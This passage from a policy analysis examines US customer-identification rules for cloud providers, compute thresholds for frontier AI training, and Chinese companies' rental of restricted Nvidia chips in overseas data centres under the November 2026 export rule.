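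The Commerce Department's proposal covers every foreign account, however small, because it originated as a response to hacking. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for frontier AI, so it would affect only customers with very large workloads.

### Eight GPUs and 10^26 operations

Quotas restrict customers far below any threshold that governments have used for frontier AI. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. If a customer trains a model on eight of them at 40 percent of that speed for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the total is

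8 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.2 × 10^21 operations.

Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 12,200 of these machine-months. That is equivalent to running one machine for about 1,000 years, or 12,200 machines with a total of about 97,500 GPUs for a month. At an illustrative $3 per GPU-hour, the training would cost about $210 million.

| What the customer rents | H100s | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
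|---|---|---|---|
| One eight-GPU machine, using an AWS quota of 192 vCPUs | 8 | 8.2 × 10^21 | About 1,000 years |
| As many as RunPod's starting limit allows at $3 an hour each | 26 | 2.7 × 10^22 | About 300 years |
| A medium-sized cluster | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^24 | About 8 years |
| A frontier-scale cluster | 97,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 30 days |

A new AWS customer has to request quota for even one H100, which would perform about a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 operations in a month. But low quotas and compute thresholds affect different customers, so a low quota is not simply a stricter threshold.

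A company that rents 97,500 GPUs has almost certainly negotiated a contract, so the provider knows whom it will bill. For this customer, Egan and Heim's scheme would mainly give the government information that the provider already has. It might also uncover owners of the company whom the provider had no commercial reason to investigate.

Someone who wants eight H100s to crack passwords or run an existing model for fraud would fall far below the threshold. A quota review might stop them, but if they passed the review or paid in advance at a smaller cloud, they could remain unidentified. Only a rule without a threshold, like the Commerce Department's, would require the provider to identify them.

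Customers can also split their work across accounts. Collecting 97,500 GPUs through RunPod's starting limit would take about 3,750 accounts, and the scattered machines would exchange data too slowly to train one large model efficiently. Multiple accounts are more useful for mining or password cracking, because each machine can work independently. Identity checks would make opening many accounts harder, because a fraudster would have to find or invent another person for each one.

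A large AI developer could try to avoid being reported by splitting its training between providers. For example, it could rent about 8,100 H100s for a year and copy the partly trained model to a new provider every three months. The training would total about 10^26 operations, but each of the four providers would host only a quarter of it. A provider that knew the full plan would have to report it under the draft rule, but one that believed it was hosting a smaller project probably would not. To discover the plan, the Commerce Department would need reports on smaller projects, which would mean monitoring many more customers.

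The interim test in Biden's order had another gap. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak would pass 10^26 operations in 60 days. But the provider would not have had to report it, because the cluster's peak would be about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second, half of what the test required. The department could have fixed this when it published its own conditions.

### Who gains from mandatory checks

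The case for mandatory identification is strongest for customers whom providers have no commercial reason to stop, such as an anonymous attacker who pays Vast.ai in advance. A legal duty would set a minimum standard for every US provider, so companies that check identities would not lose business to those that don't.

Identity checks could also keep suspended customers from returning. Providers would have to explain to the department how they would prevent foreigners who had failed verification from opening new accounts. This would strengthen commercial controls such as quotas and fraud scores, which are easier to evade when a banned customer can open an account under another identity.

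### Cost and duplication

Most commenters in 2021 expected the rule to burden providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security later estimated that it would cost a total of about $270,000 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. Its low estimate starts with 25 cloud providers, and its high estimate adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which probably don't sell cloud computing.

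The bureau assumed that checking a new account would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. It also assumed that each company would have only 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year, which seems far too low for a large cloud. At the same rate, a provider with 100,000 new foreign customers a year would spend $3.9 million. Automated checks should cost less, but even a small cost could threaten free plans. A $39 check would cost more than two months of computing for one of the free GitHub accounts that Morin studied.

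The draft would ease the burden on providers somewhat by letting them adjust their checks to the risk or apply for the exemption. The exemption would probably help large companies most, because they already have fraud teams and lawyers to prepare an application.

According to Akin Gump, some companies told the department that they already took steps to prevent malicious use and that additional safeguards would impose undue costs. This is a reasonable complaint from a provider like CoreWeave, whose sales team approves every new organisation, but it does not apply to the whole industry. Commenters in 2021 reported that providers collected no standard set of information before opening an account, although most asked for an email address and a payment method. The exemption would also address the complaint for any provider that could show its existing controls worked.

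i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the rule's scope. It argued that the definition of IaaS could cover "virtually any service provided over the Internet" where users enter information. The draft is narrower than that, because customers must be able to run software of their own choosing. However, the bureau also claimed that the definition would capture proxy services and domain name resolution, which usually route traffic without letting customers run their own software. The trade group was right that the boundary was unclear, but renting a GPU machine falls well inside it.

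### Evasion and privacy

Some 2021 commenters thought skilled hackers would avoid the identity checks. i2Coalition also complained that the department had little evidence the rule would work. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. Ho's forged licence and the deepfake videos Microsoft warns about suggest determined fraudsters could pass many checks.

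An identity check can be useful even if some people get past it. False identities cost money, a fraudster with many accounts needs many of them, and each one leaves records that may help investigators. The expense and the risk of being traced would probably deter some people who now open accounts with a disposable email address, but nobody has measured how many.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with the draft. In 2021, some commenters asked the department to ensure that providers could comply with European and Californian privacy law, while others wanted the police to get customer records more easily. The draft would require providers to protect the records, for example by encrypting them, and to give access only to employees who need it.

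These safeguards would not help a dissident abroad who wanted to rent a server without giving a name. A hostile government might obtain the records through a local reseller, or hackers might steal them. Americans would lose some privacy too, because providers would have to collect enough information from every customer to tell which were foreign. Egan and Heim's threshold would avoid most of this intrusion, since few individuals rent thousands of GPUs, but it would also miss most hackers who rent servers.

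### Moving abroad

According to Akin Gump, industry commenters warned that honest AI developers would switch to foreign clouds to avoid the identification requirements. Switching would be harder for a developer that needs tens of thousands of connected GPUs, because it has few alternatives. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered the IaaS market to be dominated by four large providers. Almost any provider would also require such a developer to identify itself to sign a contract.

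Someone who needs only one server can choose from many more companies. RedVDS, for example, used hosting companies in five countries. The small-scale attackers who prompted the US proposal would therefore find a US rule easiest to avoid. Egan and Heim recommended working with other governments towards similar rules, which would leave fewer countries where customers could avoid identifying themselves.

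India has had a similar rule since 2022. Its cybersecurity agency requires cloud and virtual server companies to record customers' validated names and addresses, their ownership and their purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the records for at least five years. The rule also covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide users' locations, and several VPN companies, including ExpressVPN, removed their servers from India in response. An ordinary cloud provider has less reason to leave than a company that sells privacy, and GPU data centres are much harder to move than VPN servers.

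Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud also require customers to register under their real names before renting servers in mainland China. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a very large AI model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and no similar requirement appears to have taken effect in any US state since.

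## Chinese companies that rent restricted chips and pay for them

The Commerce Department wrote its 2024 identification proposal mainly with anonymous foreign hackers in mind. But Chinese companies and universities that rent American AI chips are often open about who they are. They also pay their bills, and until November 2026 US law mostly allowed them to rent. Quotas, credit checks and fraud scores therefore give a provider little reason to turn them away.

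### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

US export controls apply mainly to things shipped or transmitted abroad. In 2008, a company asked the Commerce Department whether they also covered cloud computing, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that they generally did not. It reasoned that a provider exports nothing when it lets a customer run calculations on its machines, because it sends the customer no goods, software or technology. If the customer then takes the results abroad, the provider is still not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit. The bureau concluded that a provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

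The opinion had two exceptions. A provider would be exporting if it sent the customer controlled software or technical instructions. An American provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly help someone develop missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Neither exception covered training an ordinary chatbot.

The bureau reaffirmed its position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai that needed a licence to buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Singapore or California without a licence. According to the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (May 2026), licences for Nvidia's newer H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips. No such cap applied to renting, even for the more powerful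 Blackwell chips that Nvidia could not sell to Chinese customers at all.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would use them to train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models were for weapons or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

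Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, called Chinese companies' rentals "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States. Some past deals may still end in dispute, because the bureau's November 2026 rule makes assertions about their legal status that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

### Public tenders for AWS

In August 2024, Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld reported in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* that state-linked Chinese organisations were using American clouds to reach technology they could not otherwise acquire. The evidence came from 50 public tender documents, which showed 11 organisations seeking US technology or cloud services, according to Data Center Dynamics. Shenzhen University had used A100 and H100 chips through AWS, and Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College had also used advanced chips there.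 Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, and a national centre for chip-design software had used AI models on AWS or expressed interest in them.

Verdict reported that four of the 11 named AWS as a provider, although they went through intermediaries. AWS told Reuters that it complied with all applicable US laws, including trade laws. Reuters noted that providing the access did not violate US rules.

AWS's GPU quota would have been the first obstacle. At the time, the smallest AWS machine with H100s needed a quota of 192 vCPUs, so the account holder must have had at least that much. An intermediary that already rented GPUs for other clients might have had that quota before the university made its request. If it needed more, it could have told AWS that the user was a real university, which is a better justification than Ho or Parks could give.

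A credit check or fraud score would have assessed the account holder paying AWS, probably the intermediary. If AWS had looked further, it would have found a public institution that advertises its purchases and was unlikely to look fraudulent.

A location rule might have worked better. Lambda left China off its list of accepted countries in 2025. That would stop a Chinese university that gave its real address, but it might not stop one that rented through a company in another country.

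### 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta

INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, rented far more computing than a university is likely to need. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF used remotely from Shanghai. The chips were in Jakarta, although PC Gamer described them as having "made their way to China". Tom's Hardware reported that lawyers considered the arrangement legal.

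Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent. The United States had blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. In 2025, it extended its export controls to subsidiaries in which Chinese companies hold a majority, then suspended the change. Inspur's one-third stake would not have met that threshold anyway.

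Aivres sold 32 racks of servers to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat bought them after securing INF as a customer, so a quota would not have limited INF.

Indosat had good reason to check INF's finances, because it could be left with $100 million of servers if INF stopped paying. But a well-funded company with a firm plan for the machines is more likely to pass a credit check, and US policymakers worry most about Chinese AI companies like that. INF would probably have passed a fraud check too, since it was a real company and nothing in the reports suggests that it misled Indosat about its identity.

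Tan says INF's chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That may understate what the chips could do. If each had a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 percent of it, together they would perform about 5.4 × 10^24 operations in 30 days. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 would take about eight weeks, and reaching 10^26 would take about a year and a half.

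According to Tan, Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed in December 2025 to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. On the same assumptions, those chips would perform 10^26 operations in under three months. The contract is worth more than 200 times as much as the computing Ho took from AWS. Tan adds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers reserve capacity for five to seven years.

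Like CoreWeave with its long contracts, the Japanese provider presumably knew who its customer was and that the customer, Tencent, could pay. Both facts made the deal more attractive.

### The November 2026 rule

The Commerce Department changed the law on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect three days later, shortly after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) regulates the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export.

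A supplier now needs a licence to export an advanced chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. The bureau considers each application individually, so the rule is not an outright ban.

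A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the data centre starts renting to Chinese companies on this scale after it has received its chips. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". INF's and Tencent's providers may therefore need licences to continue service they have already sold.

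The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip machines, would reach the threshold. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would exceed it. The table is based on the assumption that INF's Blackwell chips are as fast as B200s.

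| Rental | Approximate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One AWS machine with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1 percent |
| 26 H100s, about the most RunPod's starting limit allows | 411,000 | 3 percent |
| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 times as much |
| Tencent's 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 times as much |

The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A data centre may have to take the customer's word that a workload is exempt, as AWS does when an applicant describes a use case.

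Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

A separate Commerce Department rule from January 2026 set conditions for licensing chips such as the H200 for China, including that the buyer screen its own customers. Those licences matter less now because Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026).

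### A new reason to turn customers down

The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. They may already have collected much of this information through credit checks. A Chinese parent company that could guarantee the bills used to count in a customer's favour, but having a Chinese parent can now make it illegal to serve the customer without a licence.

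Suppose an overseas data centre expects $10 million of profit from a $100 million contract with a customer it suspects of being Chinese-owned. If the customer is solvent, the data centre has a commercial reason to sign. But if serving the customer illegally could cost it $200 million in penalties and lost chip supplies, a 5 percent chance of being caught cancels out the expected profit. Its credit department would then have a financial reason to ask who owns the customer, as well as whether the customer can pay.

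The rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to lie. Tan warned that they could use shell companies to hide their ownership, disguise their location with VPNs, and split their work between data centres. Fraud checks might then catch some companies that would have passed if they had told the truth. A shell company with $50 million in the bank would still be hard to catch, because it could pay on time and give its own registered name.

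### Rentals the rule does not reach

A Chinese company that rents 100 H100s stays below the threshold unless other Chinese customers at the same data centre push their combined use above it. The bureau counts data centres together if they share resources and work as a single network, and counts unconnected ones separately. A company could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres, provided none of them had many other Chinese customers. Those 7,000 chips would be a poor substitute for one large training cluster but fine for running models.

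Data centres in the United States are a larger gap. The rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad. As Tan pointed out before the rule came out, a sale between American companies inside the country is not an export, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent from a data centre in Virginia. Tan had also predicted that closing only the foreign route would push Chinese companies towards American data centres.

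The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over both routes. Its Senate sponsors argue that the 2018 law behind US export controls does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bill would cover foreign users who reach controlled chips over a network when their access poses a serious national security risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50. The department would have to write regulations before any rentals were banned.

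The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to the banking committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate does not appear to have voted on it as of December 2026.

Two House members proposed a milder approach in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let cloud providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Providers have useful evidence, such as billing records. But a provider that reported a paying customer could lose the contract while a less cooperative competitor kept its customers, so voluntary reporting would probably work better against customers the provider already wanted to drop.

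### Megaspeed and the pace of enforcement

The United States has had little time to enforce the new rule, and data centres that already served Chinese companies are still within their 90-day period. The closest case to enforcement is Megaspeed, which rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China, which would have been illegal long before November 2026.

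The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a government statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

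Nvidia's list is a private control, and it may have cut off Megaspeed faster than the government did. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip sales to the company. But Nvidia acted only after investigators had asked for its records, and whatever commercial checks Nvidia made before then had not stopped Megaspeed from buying the chips.

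The case also shows how politics can slow a formal control. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed the restrictions to avoid damaging relations with China. A provider's fraud team can suspend an account without considering the effect on a trade truce.

### Whether to close remote access

Supporters of restrictions argue that it makes little sense to stop a company from buying a chip and then let it rent the same chip. The scale of the rentals strengthens their case. Chan reports that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule would probably affect training schedules for its next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could disrupt some of its plans for overseas data centres.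 Both reactions suggest that rented chips were important to the companies.

Tan also argues that the United States would gain bargaining power. A licence to buy chips slightly better than those China can make is worth less to a company that can rent the best ones.

One argument for leaving access open is that it may show the United States something about Chinese companies' progress, because US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. This argument is stronger for rentals in the United States than for rentals in Jakarta, where American agencies have less legal power. Tan thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer foreign data centres for this reason. If so, the November rule may increase what the United States can see by blocking rentals abroad first.

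Egan and Heim point out that a provider can cut off a rented chip but not one already sold, which is another argument for leaving access open. Tan adds that the United States can use the threat of a cut-off only once, so it may want to save the threat for an emergency. But a cut-off does not recover anything the customer has already made. If Tencent trained a model on 15,000 B200s and downloaded it, ending the contract would hinder its next model, but Tencent would still have the first. The US government also does not control the machines in Jakarta, so it would have to persuade or threaten Indosat to cut off access.

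Other countries have a financial reason to resist restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies. American hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Tan expects much of the region's capacity to serve Chinese customers. Foreign data centres that lose those customers might buy Chinese chips instead. They are unlikely to do so soon, because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to export, but the incentive to switch will grow as those suppliers produce more.

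China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports after the United States expanded its controls. Beijing has called the November rule "economic coercion". Lau expects Chinese companies to rely on domestic chips in the long run, as opponents of cloud restrictions had warned. But China was pushing its companies towards domestic chips before the rule, so the restrictions may speed up that change without being its main cause. For at least the next few training runs, Tencent expects to have less advanced computing than it had planned.
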